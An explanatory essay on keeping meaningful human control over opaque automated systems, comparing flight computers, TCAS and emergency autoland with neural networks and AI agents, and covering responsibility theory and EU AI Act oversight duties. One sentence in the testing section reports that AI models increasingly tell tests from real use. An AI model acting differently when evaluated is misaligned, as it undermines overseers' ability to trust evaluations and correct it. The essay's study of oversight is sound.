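# Meaningful human control over automated systems whose internals their operators cannot inspect

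## What operators can and cannot see in an automated system

An automated system is opaque to a person who cannot work out its behaviour by examining its internals. Most machines are opaque to most of their users, and this usually does not matter. It does matter when the machine can kill people or do other serious damage and somebody is responsible for controlling it. Airline pilots have had that responsibility since at least 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service with computers commanding its control surfaces, the moving panels on the wings and tail that steer an aircraft. People who supervise AI systems now have it too. But engineers can read the A320's software, whereas nobody can read a large neural network in the same way, not even the company that trained it.

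### The pilot and the flight computers

In older airliners, mechanical parts carried the pilot's movements to the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire puts computers between the pilot and those surfaces. Airbus' *Safety innovation #1* (2022) defines it as a flight control system that uses computers to process the inputs of the pilot or the autopilot.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Airbus employees Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the control loop on the company's aircraft. The pilot moves a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat. Five to seven flight control computers share the work of calculating how the control surfaces must move to change the flight path as ordered. They send commands to actuators, the hydraulic or electric devices that push the surfaces. Sensors measure how the aircraft responds and return those measurements to the computers, which adjust their commands. With the autopilot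 on, the loop is the same, but the orders come from two autopilot computers instead of the stick.

Control laws are the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and they change when sensors fail. While all three main sensor units work, the pilot has full authority within a safe range of flight, and the computers add their own commands to keep the aircraft in that range. When only one unit is left, warnings replace this automatic protection, and when none is left, the computers use a direct law, under which the aircraft handles much like an older one. The same pull on the stick can therefore have different effects under different laws, and the crew gets a clear warning about which law is in force.

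So the pilot sees modes, displays and effects, but never the code. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, concluded from long experience with complex automation that pilots need a solid understanding of its modes, operation and malfunctions. They can gain that understanding without reading software. A pilot has to know that the protections disappear when certain sensors fail, how the cockpit will show this, and how the aircraft flies afterwards.

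### Opaque to whom

Philosophers define opacity relative to a person and a time. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, quotes Paul Humphreys's standard definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. People may also need to know different things about it. In an example from *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a bank teller has to know the format in which the computer accepts a date of birth, while an applicant has to know what personal data the system holds. A buyer or regulator therefore learns very little from a claim that a system is "transparent" unless the claim specifies to whom.

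Flight software is opaque only to the operator. Conventional code may be complex, but a software analyst can explain all of it, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). Müller calls this "shallow" opacity and finds it in offices too. For example, a bank refuses a customer a credit card and says that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why if it wanted to. Shallow opacity can be remedied because somebody can provide the explanation and others can ask for it.

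A system can also be opaque to its regulator, either because its maker keeps it secret or because there is too much material to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, and least of all about models that companies use only internally. A legal duty to disclose can deal with secrecy, but it helps less with volume. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes cases where the limit is how much the institution and its staff can take in. Aviation has faced this problem for decades. The FAA says that modern aircraft are far too complex for one person to read and recall the whole design, so it relies on teams of specialists. AI makes the problem worse because, as Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*,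 developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can finish a full review of the previous version.

A large neural network is opaque to everyone, including its developer, who can print every number in it but cannot derive from them what the network will do. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists designers, users and regulators among the people to whom such systems are opaque. Whether this opacity is permanent is disputed. Müller separates systems that experts do not understand from systems that they could not understand even with their best efforts, which he calls "deep" opacity. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, has already explained some of this, so "in principle" may prove too strong.

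In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll objects to calling software inscrutable. Because people build software for a purpose and make choices along the way, Kroll argues, anyone can understand it at a higher level through its design, goals and behaviour. That is true, and it is a good answer to a company that claims it cannot understand its own system. But an operator cannot predict from a network's purpose how it will handle an untested input, which is usually what the operator needs to know.

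### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is made up of a very large number of simple calculations, each of which a person could check by hand. Each node, or "neuron", takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. If a node receives 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −1, it computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2. A common rule turns any negative total into 0, so the node would pass 0 to nodes in the next layer.

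Neural networks are opaque because a training procedure sets their weights, rather than a programmer. The procedure runs examples through the network and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network for images, early layers may come to pick out edges and later ones faces, though no programmer specified either. An engineer can trace a requirement for an aircraft to the lines of code that meet it, but no single weight meets a requirement of its own, because its value is whatever reduced the error in combination with all the others. The FAA gives the example of a network with thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that no one can trace back to a requirement, and language models have billions of weights.

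A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next in a passage. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. After the initial training, developers train the model further, on examples and with feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others, until it responds to a question with an answer or to a request for a program with code. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. A supervisor may find those steps useful, but they are also output from the network, and reading them is not the same as inspecting the calculation that produced them.

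An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, often using tools and without approval of each step. The user states a goal, and the model produces text that requests an action, such as opening a web page or changing a file. Surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Much like a pilot, the agent's operator sees the instructions, a record of actions, and the effects. But aircraft engineers can explain how the aircraft works, while the agent's engineers can explain how they trained the model but not fully how it works.

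### Sources of confidence other than inspection

The FAA credits aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and management of risks in service. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a similar list for computer simulations that no one can follow step by step: verification and validation, analysis of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. An operator who cannot inspect a machine's internals has to rely on evidence about how people built it, tests, limits imposed from outside, and experience in service.

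A regulator can use evidence of how a system was built to judge it without reading every line of code. Airbus engineers specified their flight computers in a formal graphical language, in which each symbol has a strict definition, and a tool turned much of the specification into code. The developer of a neural network can document the data and the training procedure, but according to the FAA, training breaks the links that normally connect requirements to the finished component.

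Testing examines the system as built. Airbus used an "iron bird", a ground rig with all of the system's equipment installed and powered as on the aircraft, and then up to four test aircraft that recorded more than 10,000 flight control parameters. Every test programme covers only a sample of situations. With written code, engineers can also argue from the design that the system will behave the same way in the cases between tests, but they mostly cannot make that argument for a trained network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance afterwards, and reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that an evaluation can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

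Operators can limit what a system does without understanding its internals. They can be sure, for example, that an agent with no access to a bank account cannot spend from it, even if they don't understand any of the agent's weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as ways to keep control without approving every action. But the permissions that make an agent useful can also let it do harm, as when an agent allowed to send e-mail sends the wrong one.

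Operating a system in service reveals problems its designers did not anticipate. By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire family had accumulated more than 40 million flight hours. But such a record is evidence about a particular system in particular conditions, and only part of it applies to a retrained successor. The FAA wants each new version of a trained component to go through safety assurance again.

Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that evidence external to an algorithm, including the methods behind it and the scrutiny of experts, can replace inspection altogether. On this view, a person may believe an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and the external evidence shows whether the algorithm is reliable. Durán's test case is a network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95 per cent of the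 time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still finds no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of their facial features, and tracing the features that the network used would not supply one.

The example is a good argument against relying on inspection, but it counts equally against relying on test scores alone, because no score contains the knowledge about faces and crime that exposes the classifier's flaws. Durán also counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. That standard may be enough for science, but it is far too lax for an aircraft. The operator of a dangerous machine needs to know how often it fails and what happens when it does.

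### A person in the loop

Companies and lawmakers often respond to opacity by putting a person in charge. A human "in the loop" must approve a step before the system takes it, while a human "on the loop" watches and may intervene. Wood and Rebera observe that neither arrangement ensures that the person can intervene when needed. In high-frequency trading, for instance, no human is fast enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that to intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough causal influence to do it. They warn that if either is missing, oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm that they have no power to prevent.

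In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) recounts what the operators could see from the control room. They had plenty of influence over the plant, but no instrument showed them the level of the cooling water directly, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Although the automated system had received the correct reading all along, the operators concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

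Newspapers blamed human error. Elish calls the operators a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Recent work applies the idea to AI. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a patient's triage category (a ranking of how urgently the patient needs care) with no means of checking it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse whom others blame for not catching a chatbot's recommendation of a medicine that the patient should not have.

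The main disagreement about meaningful human control is whether people who cannot inspect a system can avoid being responsible for it but powerless over it. Control is meaningful, roughly, when the system responds to human reasons and people who understand their responsibility are answerable for its outcomes. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how the AI makes its decisions. If they are right, the supervisor of a large neural network is responsible and powerless from the start. Wood and Rebera hold that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have trained judgement and enough knowledge of what the system does. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard checks the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same system were part of a weapon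 that fires by itself, there may be nobody who can stop the mistake.

Neither the guard nor the triage operator can inspect their machine. The guard has a separate view of the facts and time to use it, and the triage operator has neither, which suggests that access to the weights is not what separates real from nominal control. Aviation supports this only in part. Pilots can do without inspecting a system when its makers have inspected it, but this does not show that operators can keep control of a system that nobody can inspect.

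Anyone who has to decide whether people have meaningful control over a particular system can start by specifying what people must be able to control. The next step is to set a limit on failures and prove that the system stays within it, which requires new methods when the system is trained rather than programmed. The system then needs a simpler mode to fall back on and duplicate channels that do not all fail together. After that, it makes sense to test whether an operator can take over in time and whether a reviewer catches the errors. Once the system is in use, incident reports show which of these steps somebody got wrong.

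## Specifying the control that people must keep

A rule that "a human must stay in control" is too vague to test. It leaves open what the person controls, who the person is, and whether the person's decision overrides the machine's. A specification must settle these points before anyone builds or buys the system, because the answers determine which displays, switches and training the operator will need. Campaigners and diplomats faced this problem when they tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons.

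### From weapons to a general theory

In *Killer Robots* (April 2013), the British campaign group Article 36 responded to its government's policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The paper called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

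As the phrase spread, people stopped specifying what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out that the phrase could now mean control over attacks, over a weapon system or over the system's critical functions. A person can have one kind of control without another. An officer who can switch a weapon off controls the weapon, but may have no say in which targets it attacks. Pilots using autopilot control where the aircraft goes, while computers move its control surfaces.

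*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the slogan into a theory with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Both are adapted from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action only if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. People with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help somebody but still be unable to do it. Victims of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

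Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system does this depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A run of correct outputs therefore does not establish tracking, so an assessor has to change the circumstances and see whether the output changes as it should.

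The "system" includes the people, procedures and surroundings as well as the machine. This gives designers more than one way to improve tracking. If a self-driving car cannot drive safely around cyclists, engineers can improve the car, or the authorities can give it a lane that cyclists do not use.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon for which nobody meets this condition, although everyone involved means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

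That person does not have to be in command when the accident happens. Drunk drivers may be incapable of controlling a car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Similarly, responsibility for an aircraft accident may lie with a pilot who skipped a check before departure, or with an engineer or inspector whose work the pilot had to rely on.

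### Conditions for the person on duty

Someone far from the machine can satisfy the tracing condition. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus instead on the person supervising the system and give four conditions under which that person can reduce risk.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the supervisor's objections. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can destroy it, as can a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. The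 last condition is fitting intentions, because a supervisor who meets the other three might still not want to reduce the risk. For example, a racist in charge of university admissions software could use the override to reject applicants the software had ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results do not show how well people supervise, but a supervisor who does not feel responsible has less reason to pay attention.

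The four conditions are useful for finding weak points. A supervisor who has two seconds to react to a warning may lack epistemic access however good the display is. Requiring a report after every override may make people more careful, or it may discourage them from overriding. How fully each condition must be met depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues leave that level open, so the specification has to set it.

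### One autopilot under both accounts

On both accounts, an alert, well-trained crew has control on an ordinary flight. The aircraft follows the route the crew chose, the crew would change it if a storm appeared ahead, and the captain knows what the autopilot can do and who will be held responsible for the flight.

Suppose both pilots then fall asleep. For Sterz and colleagues, oversight has ended, since nobody in the cockpit has self-control or knows what is happening. Tracking has also weakened, because nobody would respond to the storm. But tracing survives, because responsibility still leads back to the pilots, if they reported for duty exhausted, or to the airline, if it gave them an impossible roster. A specification therefore has to cover both supervision in the cockpit, because having a responsible person does not remove the danger, and earlier decisions such as the roster.

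The accounts differ more sharply over Germanwings Flight 9525. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot clearly fails Sterz and colleagues' conditions, which require fitting intentions. Whether the flight meets the tracking condition is unclear, because the definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, since the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. By that logic the A320 was under meaningful human control until it hit the mountain. One could instead argue that the relevant reasons were those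 of the passengers, the airline or the law, in which case tracking failed completely.

### Which reasons are relevant

One attempt to close this gap is Herman Veluwenkamp's 2022 proposal, which Kozlovski (2025) discusses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which people act on, from normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, and argues that systems should track only normative reasons. The Germanwings co-pilot had motivating reasons for the descent but no normative ones, so tracking failed on Veluwenkamp's account.

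That verdict is right, but the proposal requires the machine or its designer to judge whether the operator's reasons are good. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will lose a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse.

Another proposal, from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, arranges reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as wanting to turn now, to distal ones, such as wanting to get home safely. If a rule gives distal reasons priority, a car may take control back from a driver who is steering into a collision. Designers can build systems that follow such a rule, at least where the reasons are easy to rank.

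Kozlovski's own objection is that good reasons often fail to pick out one best action. Someone may have to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either, so tossing a coin would be an odd way to decide. Kozlovski calls this underdetermination and argues that no existing version of tracking deals with it. The same problem could arise in aviation if a passenger falls ill and the crew can land soon at an airport with a short, wet runway, or half an hour later at one with a long runway and a better hospital. A computer can rank the two airports, but only by applying a weighting that somebody chose, perhaps without noticing they were making a choice.

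Kozlovski leaves the solution to future work. A specification can handle such cases in two practical ways. Its writers can fix the priority in advance and put their names to it, or they can require the machine to present the options unranked and let the operator choose. Fixing the priority suits emergencies that leave no time to think. Otherwise the operator should choose, because the operator may know something about the case that the writers did not foresee.

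### Sharing control between people, and what the law requires

No single person can exercise all of this control. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is a useful addition to Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, since a supervisor could formally meet them all without preventing any harm.

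Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers:

| Layer | Their example from medicine | Equivalent for an autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report | The crew disconnects the autopilot |
| Systemic | A designer sees performance drift over many cases and retrains the model | The manufacturer finds a pattern in flight data and changes the software |
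| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | The regulator orders a modification or grounds the type |

A regulator can ground a fleet but cannot save a flight already in trouble. That falls to the pilot, who cannot correct the software. If a specification covers only the operator, each operator has to discover a repeated fault afresh. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An organisation should state which of these it expects, because a person who can take over may be unable to do the others.

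Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues set out, the supervisors must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

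- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, *Article 14* adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

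Most of the list concerns causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that it barely covers intentions, which the law addresses only indirectly through penalties, and that it mentions the system's output but never its input. They also criticise it for mixing very concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with very vague ones, such as proper understanding. A company could install the button and still not know whether it had met the vaguer requirements.

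Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets its start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Aircraft come under separate aviation law, but the regulation requires the authorities to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

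### Whether control requires an explanation

None of these accounts explicitly requires a supervisor to understand the system's internals. Tracing requires someone who understands the system's capabilities, but Kozlovski observes that the theory is deliberately vague about whether this means knowing how the system usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, has since written that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing gaps in responsibility.

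The ethicist Alex John London made the best-known case for doing without explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without agreeing on why it works. Trials had shown that the drugs helped. Medicine has also done a great deal of harm with treatments that had convincing explanations but did not work. London concludes that regulators should ask for demonstrated accuracy and reliability in a specific use, and should not reject a more accurate system because nobody can explain it.

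In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin first criticises the separate explanations that some developers attach to opaque models. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases misleads users in the rest, and they cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rules that short also let a defendant notice if a clerk has entered the wrong number of offences.

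In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed asthmatic patients. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it because they could not see what similar rules it had learned. Testing on more records would not have exposed the error, because those records had the same pattern. London's standard can handle this case only if the trial reproduces how the hospital will use the model, including the model's effect on treatment.

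Rudin's proposal to replace opaque models with interpretable ones works best on tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records. Nobody has built an interpretable model that matches the abilities of a large language model. Where no interpretable substitute exists, people must choose between an opaque system and no AI system.

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It demands that pilots see how an AI system selected its options and the level of confidence in each. Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots indispensable, but their argument about liability is fair, because as long as pilots answer for the outcome, they need matching understanding and authority.

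How much a person must understand depends on what they have to decide. Kozlovski describes Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a candidate because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has no access to its reasons and no cause for suspicion. An explanation might have revealed the bias. Herbert could also have read the application and interviewed the candidate before seeing the recommendation, and the employer could have compared the system's results for different groups of applicants. To judge a single output, a supervisor needs either a faithful explanation or an independent view of the facts. Without one of these, the supervisor can only accept or reject everything, and the real control lies with whoever tested the system. The specification should then say so and not present the supervisor as a check on each decision.

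### Who prevails when people and machines disagree

Airbus and Boeing have made opposite choices about whether a pilot can exceed the limits set by the flight computers. On a fly-by-wire Airbus in its normal mode, the pilot cannot exceed certain limits. The A320's computers limit the bank to 67 degrees and the load on the aircraft to 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

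Supporters of Boeing's approach cite China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 its Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific, and the crew pulled out with a load of around five times gravity. The manoeuvre bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. No hard limit would have allowed it, although an aircraft with hard limits would probably not have rolled into the dive.

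Hard limits let a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back at once without stalling or breaking the aircraft. When both engines of an A320 failed over New York in 2009, the limits kept it from stalling as the captain brought it down on the Hudson River. American investigators found that the same software had also weakened the captain's nose-up commands in the last seconds. Limits also depend on sensors, and in 2008 false readings led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice in cruise, which injured more than 100 people. When the captain pulled back on the stick, the aircraft did not respond at first.

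Neither design has a clearly better accident record, and both depend on engineers being able to say exactly when the computers will intervene. Nobody can say that about a large neural network. A hard limit that simple, verified software places on an AI system is therefore much easier to justify than one that the AI system places on a pilot. Even a good limit covers only the danger its designers wrote it for, which is why the Germanwings A320 could stay within its flight limits throughout its fatal descent.

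Conflicts become more dangerous when several authorities give orders and nobody has decided which authority takes priority. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against mid-air collisions and works independently of air traffic control. A unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they could collide. If the danger becomes acute, the two units coordinate over a radio link so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend. Each crew hears its instruction, called a resolution advisory. The crews then have roughly half a minute to avoid a collision, and the coordination works only if neither crew does the opposite of what its advisory says.

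On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. In Zurich, one controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of the equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

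German investigators reported in 2004 that the crew's choice was one cause among several, and that the international and company rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The year before the Überlingen collision, two airliners had narrowly missed each other in Japan after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and that a controller who learns of an advisory must not interfere.

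In this one situation, a machine's instructions take priority over a human controller's, because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, its data are more recent than the controller's, and there is no time for discussion. Crews obey it without an explanation, as London's argument would allow, because engineers have tested it for exactly this task. The pilot keeps a narrow right to refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give one good reason to overrule such a system, that the other pilot has obviously done so, but the Boeing's crew had only seconds in the dark to discover that.

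ECA and IFALPA want a firmer rule for AI. They say an AI system should only present options, the pilot should choose one and start any action, and the pilot must be able to override any automation that takes input from an AI system. They warn that sharing authority makes it unclear who is liable, and that pilots may start choosing what protects them from blame over what is best for the flight. Their rule is a sound default for decisions that allow a minute's thought, but it can't apply universally because it assumes that there is a pilot able to choose.

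Emergency autoland lands an aircraft when the pilot can no longer control it. The FAA first approved Garmin's system in 2020, for a small Piper aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take over again by pressing the autopilot's disconnect button.

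The system's first real emergency, in December 2025, differed slightly from the kind it was designed for. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system engaged automatically. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they chose to let it continue, and it landed them safely near Denver. Meanwhile, it broadcast an automated message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. This error did no harm because the pilots could have taken back control at any moment.

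### A model specification

Suppose the operator of a business jet with TCAS and emergency autoland wants to add an AI component that proposes airports for an unplanned landing and can load a route into the autopilot. A specification of human control might read as follows.

1. The pilot controls the choice of airport and route. The component changes nothing in the autopilot until the pilot accepts a proposal.
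2. The component puts the safety of the people on board before cost and schedule. Where safety does not clearly favour one airport, it shows the options unranked and the pilot chooses.
3. For each option the pilot can check the weather, the runway length and the fuel remaining on arrival from sources that do not pass through the component.
4. The pilot can reject a proposal or cancel an accepted route with a single action, which works even if the component has failed. The operator does not penalise a pilot for doing so in good faith.
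5. A TCAS resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, and a controller's instruction takes priority over the component. The pilot may depart from any of them to avoid immediate danger.
6. If the pilot does not respond to repeated alerts, emergency autoland takes over and informs air traffic control. The pilot can take control back at any time with the disconnect button.
7. A named engineer at the manufacturer knows the component's tested limits and answers for them in writing. A named manager at the operator reviews all rejected proposals every month and has the authority to withdraw the component. The regulator receives both people's findings and can prohibit its use.
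8. Before the first flight, and after every retraining of the component, each person named here demonstrates the actions that this specification assigns to them. If one of them cannot, the component stays switched off.

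## Setting a failure limit and showing that it is met

The model specification states who chooses the airport and who can overrule whom, but not how often the component may be wrong. A limit of zero would be useless, because nobody could show that a complex system meets it. Aviation regulators set the permitted frequency of a failure according to the harm it would do. For airliners and larger business jets, the American rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one accepted way to comply.

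### Classing failures by their effects

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, and for every function they ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They do this early in the design, without needing to know how the system works inside. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An opaque component with a defined job is therefore no harder to assess at this stage than a transparent one.

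The engineers then classify each failure condition by its worst effect, and the class determines how often the condition may occur. This limit is an average probability per flight hour over the whole fleet.

| Class | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
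| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

For the two most severe classes of failure, "about" means that the FAA can accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because data on how often parts fail are rarely precise. Failures with no effect on safety have no limit, and manufacturers do not have to calculate a figure for minor failures.

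Suppose engineers assess the component that proposes airports for an unplanned landing. If it shows nothing, the failure is minor, because the pilot looks for an airport in the usual way. If it proposes a runway that is too short and displays a false length for it, a pilot who checks the length elsewhere will reject the proposal, but one who doesn't may run off the end at speed.

A failure's class can thus depend on an assumption about how the crew will respond. The FAA lets manufacturers count on the crew to limit the damage if the crew will notice the failure, has time to act and needs no exceptional skill. But it does not consider the probability of a crew mistake feasible to calculate. Once specialists judge that a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can treat the correct response as certain. This is a weakness in the method, because one yes-or-no judgement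 can move a failure into a class that is allowed to occur a hundred times as often. Boeing relied on such a judgement when it rated malfunctions of a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic.

A second requirement is that no single failure may be catastrophic, regardless of its probability. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so two computers that share a power supply may count as a single part. The FAA exempts failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out, but a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to show that a failure qualifies.

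### Where one in a billion comes from

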